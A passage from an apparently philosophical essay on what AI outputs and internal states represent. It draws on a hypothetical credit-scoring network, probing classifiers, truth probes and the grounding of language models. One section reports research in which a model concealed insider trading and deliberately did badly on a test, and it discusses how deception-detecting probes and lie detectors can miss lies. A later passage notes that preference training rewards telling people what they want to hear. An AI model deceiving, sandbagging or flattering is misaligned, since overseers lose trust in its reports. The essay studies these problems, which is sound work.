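Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects to Shea's preference for the most direct explanation. On Shea's view, the cell's correlation with food explains the frog's success more directly than its correlation with small dark things, which explains that success only if we add that small dark things are usually food. Egan answers that both correlations are objective and that the frog exploits both. The one with food looks more direct only because Shea has already described the task as getting nutrients. She concludes that choosing between the correlations reflects theorists' preference for simple explanations. She considers talk of content a convenient gloss on mechanisms and correlations that could explain the frog's behaviour without it.

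Shea holds that correlations objectively do or do not causally explain an outcome, and that other sciences assume the same. He also says that anyone who accepts the mechanism and its history but denies that they involve content is only disputing the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, because she thinks the explanation is complete without mentioning content.

Her objection seems stronger for SmartCredit than for frogs. Frogs need food however we describe them, whereas we can describe SmartCredit's task either as matching labels or as finding defaulters. If the task is matching labels, the correlation with labels is the direct one, and the correlation with defaults matters only because labels usually follow defaults. If the task is finding defaulters, the order is reversed. The training procedure alone may not determine which description is right.

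Some interpretations of the output could still be better than others. Once the bank has told Lucie that the output is about default, she can point out that the output is false. But the standard for calling it false would then come partly from the bank's account of what the program is for.

### A network with no past

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of a man. This "Swampman" walks and talks as the man does, but has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If content depends on history, his states have no content, at least at first, a conclusion many philosophers find hard to believe.

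Landau and Keren point out that the example matters for AI systems, which have no evolutionary history either. In a closer machine version, an engineer fills a network with random weights that happen to match SmartCredit's exactly. (If there are 150,000 weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2^2,400,000.) Unlike a copied network, this twin can't inherit anything from the original. It outputs "high risk" for the same people, but according to both anchoring and teleosemantics, its outputs aren't about anything.

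Shea accepts this result for simple systems. He imagines two machines that form by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser just as reliably reaches slightly too far to the side, so objects bounce off the edge of its hand. If whatever a machine does reliably counts as success, Misser succeeds when it misses, and an occasional catch is a failure. If a random change then made Catcher behave like Misser, nothing would determine, without a history, whether it had started failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one. Representation is supposed to explain success and failure, so in Shea's view there is nothing yet for it to explain.

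He adds that such a machine would soon acquire content if it learned from feedback. This makes his theory easier to accept than one that requires an evolutionary history, on which Swampman's states would lack content even after a long life. The reply doesn't by itself cover the twin network, because a bank normally fixes a program's weights before using it, so the program doesn't learn from use. But Shea also allows people to give a system a function by adopting it for a purpose, and the bank would presumably test the twin before relying on it. If the bank keeps the twin because it does well on labelled cases, then matching labels is part of why the twin is still there, which gives it an etiological function.

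The strange result that the twin's outputs are neither true nor false therefore lasts only until somebody tests or uses the twin. Until then, no one is relying on those outputs, so accepting the result does little harm.

### What people use the program to do

Another response bases content on present use. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference, Iwan Williams (2026) argues that AI systems are artefacts, so their functions may come from people's intentions rather than from training. An AI system has the *system-level deployment function* of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained to predict the next piece of text.

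Giving functions to the parts of a network is harder, since nobody designed them individually. The philosopher C. Hurshman argues that engineers' intentions can't give functions to the parts of an opaque network, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but Williams holds that forming the structures was still the minerals' function, because it contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Likewise, a network component has the *component-level deployment function* of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. If SmartCredit's job is to find likely defaulters, and a unit helps by carrying information about late payments, then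 carrying that information is the unit's function.

Williams sets three requirements for a theory of functions in AI:

| Requirement | How deployment functions meet it |
|---|---|
| A component can malfunction | People expect the system to do a certain job, so a component that doesn't make its usual contribution is failing |
| A component can misrepresent | If its function is to carry information about a condition, it misrepresents when it doesn't carry that information |
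| The function is relevant to researchers' explanations | It concerns the job that people now use the system to do |

Etiological functions also meet the first two requirements, so Williams's case for replacing them depends on the last. *Interpretability* researchers, who study the internal workings of models, usually want to predict models' failures, correct their bad behaviour and make them more useful. Williams argues that these aims concern what the model does for us now, which may differ from what training selected it to do.

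The twin network is not a problem for this theory. Once a bank uses it to assess applicants, it has the same deployment function as SmartCredit, and its history is irrelevant.

### One program with two uses

Suppose the network in the original SmartCredit really responds to renting. A bank uses it to find likely defaulters, and an insurance company uses it to find renters who might buy insurance for their belongings. Both run Lucie's file and get "high risk". If present use determines content, the output is false at the bank, because Lucie pays on time, and true at the insurer, because she rents. If training history determines content, the output means the same thing in both places.

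Williams could accept this result. The same mark can mean different things in different codes, and each company would still have a standard for judging the output correct or incorrect. The history-based theories might also eventually imply the same result as his. If the insurer keeps the program because it has been good at finding renters, the program is acquiring a new etiological function there.

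It is harder to determine what a component that responds to renting represents. At the insurer, it contributes by carrying information about who rents. At the bank, it also contributes if renters default more often than owners. We could say that it does so by carrying information about renting, which happens to predict default, or by carrying information about default. The definition of a component-level function doesn't determine which description is correct, so the frog's problem arises here too, even though the definition doesn't appeal to evolution or training.

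Mistaken users raise a further difficulty. Suppose a landlord wrongly believes that SmartCredit identifies violent people, and uses it to screen his tenants. Use is enough for a system-level deployment function, so the program now has the function of identifying violent people. If it outputs "low risk" for a violent man who pays his bills, that would seem to be false, but it is more natural to say that the landlord has misunderstood a true output. Cappelen and Dever's case of the perverse programmer, whose skin-cancer detector displayed verdicts of murder, raises much the same objection.

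Williams can partly answer this with the requirement that components contribute. If nothing in the network helps to identify violent people, none of its internal states has the function of carrying information about violence, whatever the landlord thinks. For the program as a whole, we could give the designers' purpose priority over the landlord's, but then we would need a rule for ranking purposes, and present use would no longer determine the function by itself.

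### Why the component is there

Defenders of etiological functions can also object that deployment doesn't explain why a system has the parts it has. The philosopher Larry Wright held that to give a thing's function is to say that it "is there because it does Z." If a unit in SmartCredit responds to late payments, this is because responding to them reduced the error in training. The bank's present use of the program can't explain how the unit got there. Shea similarly objects to theories that base function on future benefits, because a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain present behaviour. He also objects that almost anything might turn out to be useful in too many ways.

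Even the Roman concrete may have the kind of history that Williams wants to do without. If builders kept using a recipe because their harbour walls lasted, the minerals were in later walls partly because of what they had done in earlier ones. The two theories then disagree only about the first wall, where Williams would say that the minerals already had their function, provided that the builders wanted the wall to withstand the sea.

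Williams can reply that a researcher repairing a model needs to know what a unit does, not how it arose. That is often true, but history can help with predicting failures, which is one of the aims on Williams's list. Someone who knows that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training can guess that the CoinRun agent will run past it when it is elsewhere, which they couldn't guess from knowing only that people now use the agent to collect coins. This answers Williams's point about relevance but doesn't prove his theory false, because history can be useful evidence here even if it doesn't determine content.

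The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied may provide the strongest reason to include training history in an account of content. Its scores were about need if deployment determines content, but about cost if training does. Shea could accept both descriptions, because his theory allows a system to have conflicting functions, as when someone uses a glow-worm as a light-sensitive switch. But describing the scores as about cost better explains why changing the training label improved the software.

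## Do the labels also fix what a network's internal states represent?

After asking about her score, Lucie points to a unit in the middle of SmartCredit that has just produced the number 13,483 and asks what that number indicates about her. The bank replies that no single point in the network means anything, and that it learns something only from the network as a whole. Cappelen and Dever don't answer her question either. They call their focus on outputs a limitation, and near the end of the book they admit they have revealed "nothing of the internal reasoning" behind a verdict.

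Lucie can use their own view to press the point. They hold that reasons have content, just as verdicts do, so if late payments were SmartCredit's reason for rating her high risk, something inside the program must stand for late payments. They also hold that content depends on facts outside the network, so nobody will find it by studying the network's calculations alone. The labels are the obvious candidates for those outside facts.

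### Many routes to one answer

The labels constrain only the final answer. Suppose assessors label applicants "high risk" when they owe more than half their yearly income, and income consists of salary and other earnings. One applicant has a salary of 30,000, other earnings of 10,000 and debts of 25,000. Two small networks could process her file like this:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
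| First unit | salary plus other earnings: 40,000 | debts minus half the salary: 10,000 |
| Second unit | debts: 25,000 | half the other earnings: 5,000 |
| Final step | second unit minus half the first: 5,000 | first unit minus second: 5,000 |

A positive result means "high risk". The two networks give the same result for every possible applicant, so no label could fit one better than the other. But network A has a unit that adds up income and network B doesn't. So the labels alone can't determine whether a network contains anything that represents income.

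One could extend the theory to a network's internal states by saying that a state represents whatever it has to carry information about for the network to match the labels. This is close to Shea's idea that a state represents the condition whose correlation with the state best explains the system's success. Here, success is measured by the labels.

We should read "has to" with the rest of the network held fixed. Given network A's final step, the network matches the labels only if the first unit's number is the applicant's income. If "has to" meant that every successful network needs the information in one place, network B would show that nothing has to represent income. The labels set the standard of success, and the learned weights determine what each unit must do to meet it. So even someone who prefers the labels-only reading for outputs has to consider what the network has learned when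 asking what its internal states represent.

This proposal allows for errors in internal representations. Suppose that after training, the first unit of network A counts salaries but ignores other earnings. The network will wrongly classify a freelancer with a salary of 10,000, other earnings of 60,000 and debts of 20,000 as high risk, because the unit represents her income as 10,000 instead of 70,000.

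But if only 2 per cent of the training applicants had earnings besides salary, a unit that tracked salary would let the network match nearly all the labels. We would again need a measure of simplicity and a threshold for a good enough fit to decide whether the unit misrepresents the freelancer's income or correctly represents her salary.

An internal state can also be accurate when the output isn't. If prejudiced assessors label every self-employed applicant "high risk", the network needs to carry information about who is self-employed to reproduce those labels. A unit that carries this information may represent every applicant's employment status correctly, even though the verdicts it contributes to are unfair and, if "high risk" means likely to default, often false.

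### What a probe can find

In a real network, researchers don't know in advance what any unit does. To find out, they often train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a property from the network's internal activity.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether SmartCredit's third layer carries information about income. She keeps the network's weights fixed, runs 2,000 applicants' files through it and records the layer's 128 numbers for each. She then uses tax records to label each applicant's income "above average" or "below average". She trains a probe to predict these labels from the 128 numbers for 1,500 of the applicants and tests it on the other 500. If it does well, the layer contains information that the probe can use to predict whether an applicant's income is above average.

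The researcher has added a second labelled set to train the probe. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, the result depends on the probe and its data as well as on the original network and its data. If everyone with a high income in her sample also owns a home, the probe may be detecting home ownership instead of income. If tax is a fixed share of income, a probe for tax paid will do exactly as well as a probe for income. *DirectProbe* (2021) adds that the result can depend on the type of classifier, its starting weights and how it is trained. The doubts about what "high risk" stands for therefore apply to the probe's output too.

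A successful probe may also show less about the network than it seems to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a language model's internal activity normally contains exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the original sentence. Processing can't add information about the sentence, and processing doesn't lose any if different sentences always produce different activity. For the same reason, a sufficiently powerful probe could find income in a network with random weights if income could be worked out from the file.

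In 2019, the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns, rather than from the network's representations. They gave each word a random category, which it kept wherever it occurred. The original network wasn't trained on these categories, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's category. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

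For SmartCredit, we could toss a coin for each occupation and train a probe to predict the result. Suppose a large probe scores 95 per cent on income and 90 per cent on the coin tosses, while a simple one scores 88 per cent and 55 per cent. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 33 for the simple probe. The simple probe therefore gives better evidence that the network has already put income into a usable form.

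*Information-Theoretic Probing* rejects this kind of restriction. It argues that learning the task and finding the information are the same thing, so researchers should always use the best probe they can. That works well for measuring how much information there is, but the proposal about what a state has to carry concerns information that the rest of the network can use, and a powerful probe may extract much that the next layer can't. *Conditional probing* (2021) takes a middle course by measuring how much usable information the activity offers beyond a chosen baseline.

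### Observing a chess network

In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) uses probes to define what parts of a network stand for. Allen calls the network under study the *object model* and the probe an *observer model*. A group of units *denotes* a property, to a given threshold, if some observer model can predict it from those units with a score above that threshold.

The object model in Allen's experiment had three layers of 128 units. It learned from 633,586 chess positions to predict which piece a strong human player would move next, and it was right for 37 per cent of new positions. Allen then trained observer models to predict whether White was ahead in *material*, meaning that White's pieces were worth more than Black's. The object model's training labels did not include this property.

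A simple observer model with access to all the units got an *F1 score* of 0.86. This score combines the share of the observer's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Two units each gave the same score on their own, and Allen concludes that each denotes material advantage.

However, White was ahead in 76 per cent of the positions. An observer that always answered "yes" would be right 76 per cent of the time and would miss no true cases, so its F1 score would be

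2 × 0.76 × 1 / (0.76 + 1) ≈ 0.86

The single units may therefore have given the observer no information. There is better evidence that the network as a whole carried some information about material, because two more complex observers reached 81 per cent accuracy on new positions. The simple observer reached 77 per cent, barely above the 76 per cent it would have got by always answering "yes".

Allen suggests using observer models to check loan programs for discrimination. A bank could remove race and gender from the files, train its program, and then test whether an observer can predict race and gender from the program's activity. If so, Allen says, we can infer that the program has learned to discriminate by proxy. But the observer might succeed just because the remaining entries in the file predict race and the activity preserves those entries, even if the program's decisions don't depend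 on that information.

### Information, use and error

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) makes the same criticism of probes generally: they can reveal what information is present but not whether the model uses it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of internal activity represents a property:

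| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Information | The activity carries information about the property |
| Use | The system uses that information to perform its task |
| Misrepresentation | The activity could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input |

To test whether a network uses information, researchers have to change its activity and see what happens. Harding's test removes the information about the property while leaving the activity otherwise as it was. In network A, we could replace the first unit's 40,000 with the average income, say 60,000. The final step then gives 25,000 − 30,000 = −5,000, and the applicant changes from high risk to low risk, contrary to her label, so the network was using the information. Suppose network B has a left-over unit that also adds up income, but every later unit gives it a weight of zero. A probe could read income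 from it perfectly, yet changing its number would never change a verdict. On Harding's conditions, and on the proposal about what a state has to carry, that unit doesn't represent income.

It can be hard to remove information about one property without removing information about another. Some methods repeatedly train a simple probe and delete whatever part of the activity it relied on. If richer applicants also tend to be older, using such a method to delete information about wealth may also delete information about age, and a drop in performance won't show which one the network needed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report that Harding criticises one widely used method for this reason.

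Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers often want to explain a network's failures. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. We can test this by changing the model's internal activity for the word so that it indicates a noun. If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, we have some evidence that the original activity misrepresented the word.

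Others see no need for the condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also prefers a general account of representation that isn't relative to a task. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein find the condition redundant for their purposes, since they already assess a state by its accuracy and its use. But dependence on a task is not much of a drawback for SmartCredit, because the labels define one, and Lucie cares about the number 13,483 largely because it might be wrong about her.

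We can't tell from correlation alone when such a number is wrong, because the disjunction problem arises inside the network too. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpretability research, applies the cow-at-night example to a network's internal pattern for *horse* and suggests looking at what training optimised the pattern to do.

A reader's reply to the dialogue proposes a different test, based on what the network predicts next. If the pattern leads the network to predict brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the pattern means. If the network confidently predicts a horse and the light reveals a cow, it was mistaken. This test fits the proposal about what a state has to carry, because both depend on how the rest of the network uses the state. But it only works for networks that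 make further predictions, and SmartCredit predicts only the label.

### Single units and directions

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that carries the content. In the word "horse", the vehicle is a string of five letters and the content is horses. Williams and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both vehicles and contents. Two networks could represent the same content, such as income, with different vehicles, one using a single unit and the other a pattern spread over fifty.

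Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that networks probably learn some human concepts but don't store them in single units. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. These requirements are close to Harding's information and use conditions.

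He applies them to a well-known study of image networks by David Bau and colleagues, who used pictures in which people had marked where they saw an airplane, grass and so on. For each picture, the researchers compared the marked region with the region where a given unit was most active by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two regions covered. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if this ratio was above 4 per cent.

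Freiesleben notes that even the best examples shown reached only 30 per cent. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because if the two regions are the same size, a ratio of 30 per cent means that about 46 per cent of each lies inside the other. The 4 per cent threshold is much harder to defend, because a unit can pass it when less than 8 per cent of each region lies inside the other.

In one network, up to 37 units counted as detectors for "airplane". A follow-up study removed units and found that accuracy on the affected category usually fell by around 8 per cent, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that even removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, but this doesn't follow. If the 37 units have similar functions, removing one should have a small effect whether or not they jointly represent airplanes. Only removing them together would test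 the inference. The result still counts against the claim that any single unit is *the* representation of airplanes. Freiesleben also cites experiments in which discouraging units from specialising in particular categories sometimes improved a network's performance, so good performance doesn't require specialised units.

A concept's vehicle may instead be a *direction*, a particular combination of increases and decreases across many units. To find one, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's activity to separate pictures that contain the concept from pictures that don't. They then test whether the network uses the direction that separates the two groups by pushing the activity along it and seeing whether the prediction changes. Freiesleben reports that this method revealed that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that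 another associated aprons with women. The method can still misidentify what a direction stands for. If basketballs are the only orange things in the examples, the "basketball" direction may stand for orange.

### Probes for truth

The doubts about probes matter most when researchers use them to look for a model's beliefs. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave language models true and false statements about cities and other topics, and trained a probe to distinguish the true ones from the false ones using the models' internal activity. They described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". If they were right, a probe could serve as a lie detector by showing when a model states something it internally represents as false.

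Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels for truth. Their method replaces the labels with a scoring rule for consistency. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one high and the other low. But many properties besides truth switch between a statement and its negation. One example is *being what most people believe*, which differs from truth only where most people are wrong.

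Levinstein and Herrmann raised two objections to these studies. The first was that the probes generalised poorly, since those trained on ordinary statements often failed on simple negations of them. A probe that detects truth should classify "Paris is not in France" correctly, so these probes had presumably learned some other property that correlated with truth in their training examples. The second was that neither study had shown that the models used the information the probes detected. A belief should affect what its owner does, so a direction that correlates with truth but doesn't influence the model's answers doesn't count as one.

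Later work addressed both points. According to Williams and colleagues, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark compiled new sets of statements to deal with the failures to generalise, and altered the models' activity to check that the directions they found affected the outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein then proposed that a belief-like state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. They think a state can meet these standards to different degrees, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a model has beliefs.

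More recently, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained simple probes to detect deception, using examples such as a model's answers when instructed to be honest or to lie. They then tested the probes in quite different situations, including some where the model, Llama 3.3 70B, concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. When one deceptive and one honest response were picked at random, the probe gave the deceptive one the higher score 96 to 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the situation. With a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

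These results show strong transfer to new data, but they would not make the probe a dependable lie detector. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of the responses it flags will be honest. *Liars' Bench* (2025) tested lie detectors on seven collections of lies and honest answers from four models. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those a reader couldn't have identified from the conversation alone.

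A probe that succeeds in these tests may also be detecting something other than deception, such as a conflict between the model's instructions and its answer. Researchers can rule out such alternatives one at a time by testing cases where deception occurs without the alternative, or the reverse. This method is more limited for truth, because people have to supply the labels. As with the imaginary reporter for the diamond vault, labels on statements that people can check fit *what a well-informed person would conclude* as well as they fit *true*.

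### How much eight labels can teach

If labels determined internal content in any detail, we might expect coarse labels to produce coarse internal states. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested something close to this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*. They trained image networks on about a million ImageNet photographs, replacing the usual 1,000 categories with between 2 and 64 broad ones. They kept the photographs, the type of network and the training settings the same. If categories are equally common, a label carries 3 bits of information when there are eight of them and about 10 bits when there are 1,000.

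To make the broad categories, the researchers recorded an existing network's activity for every photograph, found the direction in which that activity varied most, and split the photographs in half along it. Splitting along a second direction as well gave four categories, and adding a third gave eight. They then trained new networks on these categories from random starting weights.

Mehta and Bonner tested whether the trained networks organised pictures as people do. For each pair of pictures, they measured how much a network's activity differed between the two, then checked whether ranking the pairs by difference gave a similar order for the network and a person. They used brain scans of eight people, electrode recordings from two macaques, and 4.7 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures.

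Networks trained with as few as eight categories could match or exceed the 1,000-category network in agreement with the brain data from areas that handle complex visual information. Training made little difference to agreement with early visual areas, which respond to simpler aspects of a picture. An eight-category network agreed with the human judgments more than every other model in the comparison, including much larger ones. Even when trained on only 10,000 photographs, networks with broad categories agreed with people more than the 1,000-category network trained on the full set. The eight-category network also separated animals, food and vehicles in pictures it had never seen, although none of these was one of its labels.

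A small number of labels is enough only if they divide the photographs in a suitable way. When the researchers divided them by the colour and brightness of their pixels, networks trained on those labels agreed with the brain data less than an untrained network did.

One worry is that the successful labels came from networks that had already learned a great deal. Each label carries only 3 bits, but as Mehta and Bonner acknowledge, this doesn't limit how much knowledge went into setting the boundaries between categories. They therefore tried eight handmade categories, one for each combination of natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These did about as well as the 1,000 categories on the human brain data and better on the human judgments, though slightly worse than the best labels from existing networks. The handmade categories only reduce the worry, because a language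 model suggested the first version, which the researchers then corrected.

These results count against the idea that internal states copy the categories in the labels. To sort a horse as natural and a car as artificial, a network may need to respond to legs, fur and wheels, which are not among the labels. The photographs and the network's design help determine which of these intermediate properties it learns. The proposal about what a state has to carry can allow for this, since a state that responds to fur can represent fur if the network relies on that state to match the label "natural".

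The results don't establish what any particular state represents. The measure compares patterns of similarity, and as Landau and Keren object, two systems can arrange their states in the same way without those states being about the same things. To find out whether the eight labels give a network's distinction between animals and food any content, we would have to remove that distinction from its activity and see whether the network still sorted the photographs correctly. If it did, the distinction might be a by-product of training that the network never uses, like the leftover income unit in network B.

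## What takes the place of labels in a language model?

In a stage called *pretraining*, developers show a language model the beginning of a passage of existing text and have it predict what comes next. Nobody labels the text the way SmartCredit's assessors labelled loan files. The model predicts one *token* at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, but we can treat every token as a word.

Given "The cat sat on the", for example, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.4 to "mat" and 0.001 to "banana". If the passage continues with "mat", "mat" is the label. The scoring rule is log loss, which here is −log 0.4, or about 0.40 in base 10. The update rule changes the weights to make "mat" more probable after those words. Developers repeat this over hundreds of billions of words.

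### A prediction about text

To apply the simplest-property formula to these labels, suppose that 1,000 passages in the training text contain the words "her skin looked", and that 300 of them continue with "red". The woman's skin was red in 270 of these, and the writer was mistaken in the other 30. Her skin was also red in 140 of the remaining 700 passages, but the writer chose another word, such as "sore".

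*Being followed by "red"* matches every label, so it scores 0. *Being about a woman with red skin* disagrees with 30 + 140 labels, so it scores 0.17. More text won't remove this difference, because writers will keep describing red skin in other ways. The first property is also simple, so on the labels-only reading the output is about text, specifically the next word being "red". The learned-behaviour reading gives a similar result. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so if those three words are the model's only input, its best output for "red" is 0.3, the share of passages in which "red" comes next.

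This content suits pretraining, where the model can be right or wrong about the next word of a real passage, but it doesn't suit a conversation. To write a reply, the program picks a word using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this. If a printed "red" meant only that the next word was "red", printing it would make it true, and a chatbot that said Sydney was the capital of Australia would have made no mistake. So either the chatbot's sentence gets its content about cities from somewhere else, or it has no such content.

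### Words or rashes

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin accepted roughly the literal result for plain language models, but not for every chatbot. He starts from the whole system's function and asks what information the system needs to perform it. A medical chatbot's function is to work out what is wrong with someone and recommend what to do. It would probably build up a record of the user's condition, for instance that she has a red patch on her calf and lives in the tropics. Its diagnosis is likely to be right only if the record is accurate, so the record represents skin and rashes, even though the chatbot receives only text. Butlin has since modified his view, according to Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024).

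The function of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to continue text in a probable way. Butlin concludes that this required it to represent words and their statistics, but not skin or rashes.

One objection is that GPT-3 often answered factual questions correctly. It got 64.3 per cent right on one trivia test without seeing any examples first. Butlin replies that what sentences commonly say tends to match the facts. A model could name Richard I as the king before John because it represents that John succeeded Richard, or because it represents that sentences saying so are common. He prefers the second explanation because we can also expect such a model to repeat common misconceptions.

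People also use language models to find things out about the world, which might give the models a function beyond text. Butlin distinguishes a *proper* function, the intended performance that guided how someone made or modified a thing, from an *expedient* function, a use that had no influence on the thing's form, such as opening a paint tin with a screwdriver. In Butlin's view, only proper functions fix content, because content is supposed to explain behaviour by what shaped the system. Iwan Williams's deployment functions, by contrast, can come from use alone.

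Even if Butlin was right about GPT-3, his argument allows that most of today's chatbots may represent rashes, because developers train them further after pretraining. If developers do this to make a model answer medical questions correctly, giving correct answers becomes one of its proper functions.

### From the world to the model through text

A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller suggests that no amount of text is enough to fix what a language model's representations are about. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers them itself. It has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean only what the castaways read into them.

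*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) defends the opposite view. Its final version (2026) sets two conditions for a model's internal states to be about the world. The states must have suitable causal and informational links to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. People write about coconuts because of their dealings with them, so text carries information about coconuts. The link is indirect, but so are many of our own links to things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they have heard or read about it.

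For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *preference tuning*, a kind of fine-tuning in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. In one method, *direct preference optimisation*, judges compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so. If the judges consider only which answer contains more truth, some patterns of internal activity will survive because they carry information about the world that helps the model answer accurately. Carrying that information then becomes their function. The model can still state falsehoods when those patterns fail to perform this function.

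Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a model's states have content, since models already write impressively before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how well a system performs and whether its states have content are separate questions. This seems right, since they can point to simple animals whose internal states have content.

Søgaard (2025) raises a different objection in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*. Søgaard imagines a pretrained model that already does so well that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The models before and after fine-tuning are identical, but on this view only the second refers to things in the world. If people then copied both, the internet would fill up with identical files, only some of them meaningful, which Søgaard considers absurd.

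The idea that two models with identical weights could differ in what their states represent may be less absurd than it sounds. The letters "gift" spell a word for a present in English and for poison in German, and nobody could tell which from the letters alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar result for a model that happens to reach the same weights in pretraining as another model reaches through preference tuning. The first model's states would lack whatever content the second model's states got from that tuning.

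In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that what matters is how representations connect with things in the world, but holds that the problem is still unsolved.

### What prediction can select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough to fix what a model's representations are about. There are far more descriptions of situations than situations, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences.

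The main example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is a model called Othello-GPT. In Othello, players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares, and a move can turn over the opponent's pieces. Li and colleagues trained the model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to predict mostly legal moves. Probes trained on its internal activity could classify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one square per board.

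To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its internal activity to indicate a different position, and the predicted moves changed to suit that position. The model had also not simply memorised games. Every game begins with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, the model did equally well on those games. Nanda and colleagues later found that the model encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view.

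Goldstein and Levinstein cite a suggestion that the model gets from the position to a move by applying thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. This would not rule out a representation of the board, since the rules could take that representation as their input.

A bigger difficulty is that the list of moves, together with the rules, completely determines the position, even if nobody ever played the game on a real board. The experiment therefore shows that predicting text can select for states that track something the text never mentions, but not that those states are about anything outside the game's notation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* compares the rules of Othello to a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. The words "her skin looked" don't determine the colour of anyone's skin in the way that a list of moves determines a position.

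Models trained on ordinary text provide more relevant evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of one such model, Llama 2. As with other probe results, this doesn't by itself show that the model uses the information.

Goldstein and Levinstein's comparison of training with natural selection offers a general reason why prediction could give internal states functions concerning the world. On their view, a pattern of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the model's error. Unlike random mutation, training changes the weights in a direction that reduces the error. They think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes distinguish between normal and abnormal performance.

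They add that a model may represent the world as a means of predicting words. A model that has to continue physics textbooks could do better if it represented some physics. This is a good reply to Butlin. Just as a heart has the function of pumping blood because this helps an animal survive, part of a model could have the function of tracking a physical quantity because this helps the model predict words.

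But training rewards a model for tracking the truth only as far as this helps it predict the text. Suppose 80 per cent of the passages that answer a certain question give a popular wrong answer and 20 per cent give the right one. If the model can't tell which kind of passage it is reading, it does best by giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.8, for an average log loss (base 10) of about 0.22. If it gave the right answer a probability of 0.9, its loss would be about 0.81. If the right answer appears mainly in textbooks, the model does even better by storing both answers and using the one that suits the source. One of its internal states could then represent the fact while its output remains a prediction about text. But that state might instead represent *what textbooks say*, because this differs from the fact only where the textbooks are wrong.

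### What raters' choices fix

Preference labels record which of two answers a person chose, not whether either answer is true. Goldstein and Levinstein note that training first rewards good predictions of text and then rewards models that "tell people what they want to hear".

The best-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, adds a further step. Developers use the raters' choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a number. In the usual version, if answers A and B get scores of r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater will prefer A is taken to be

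1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

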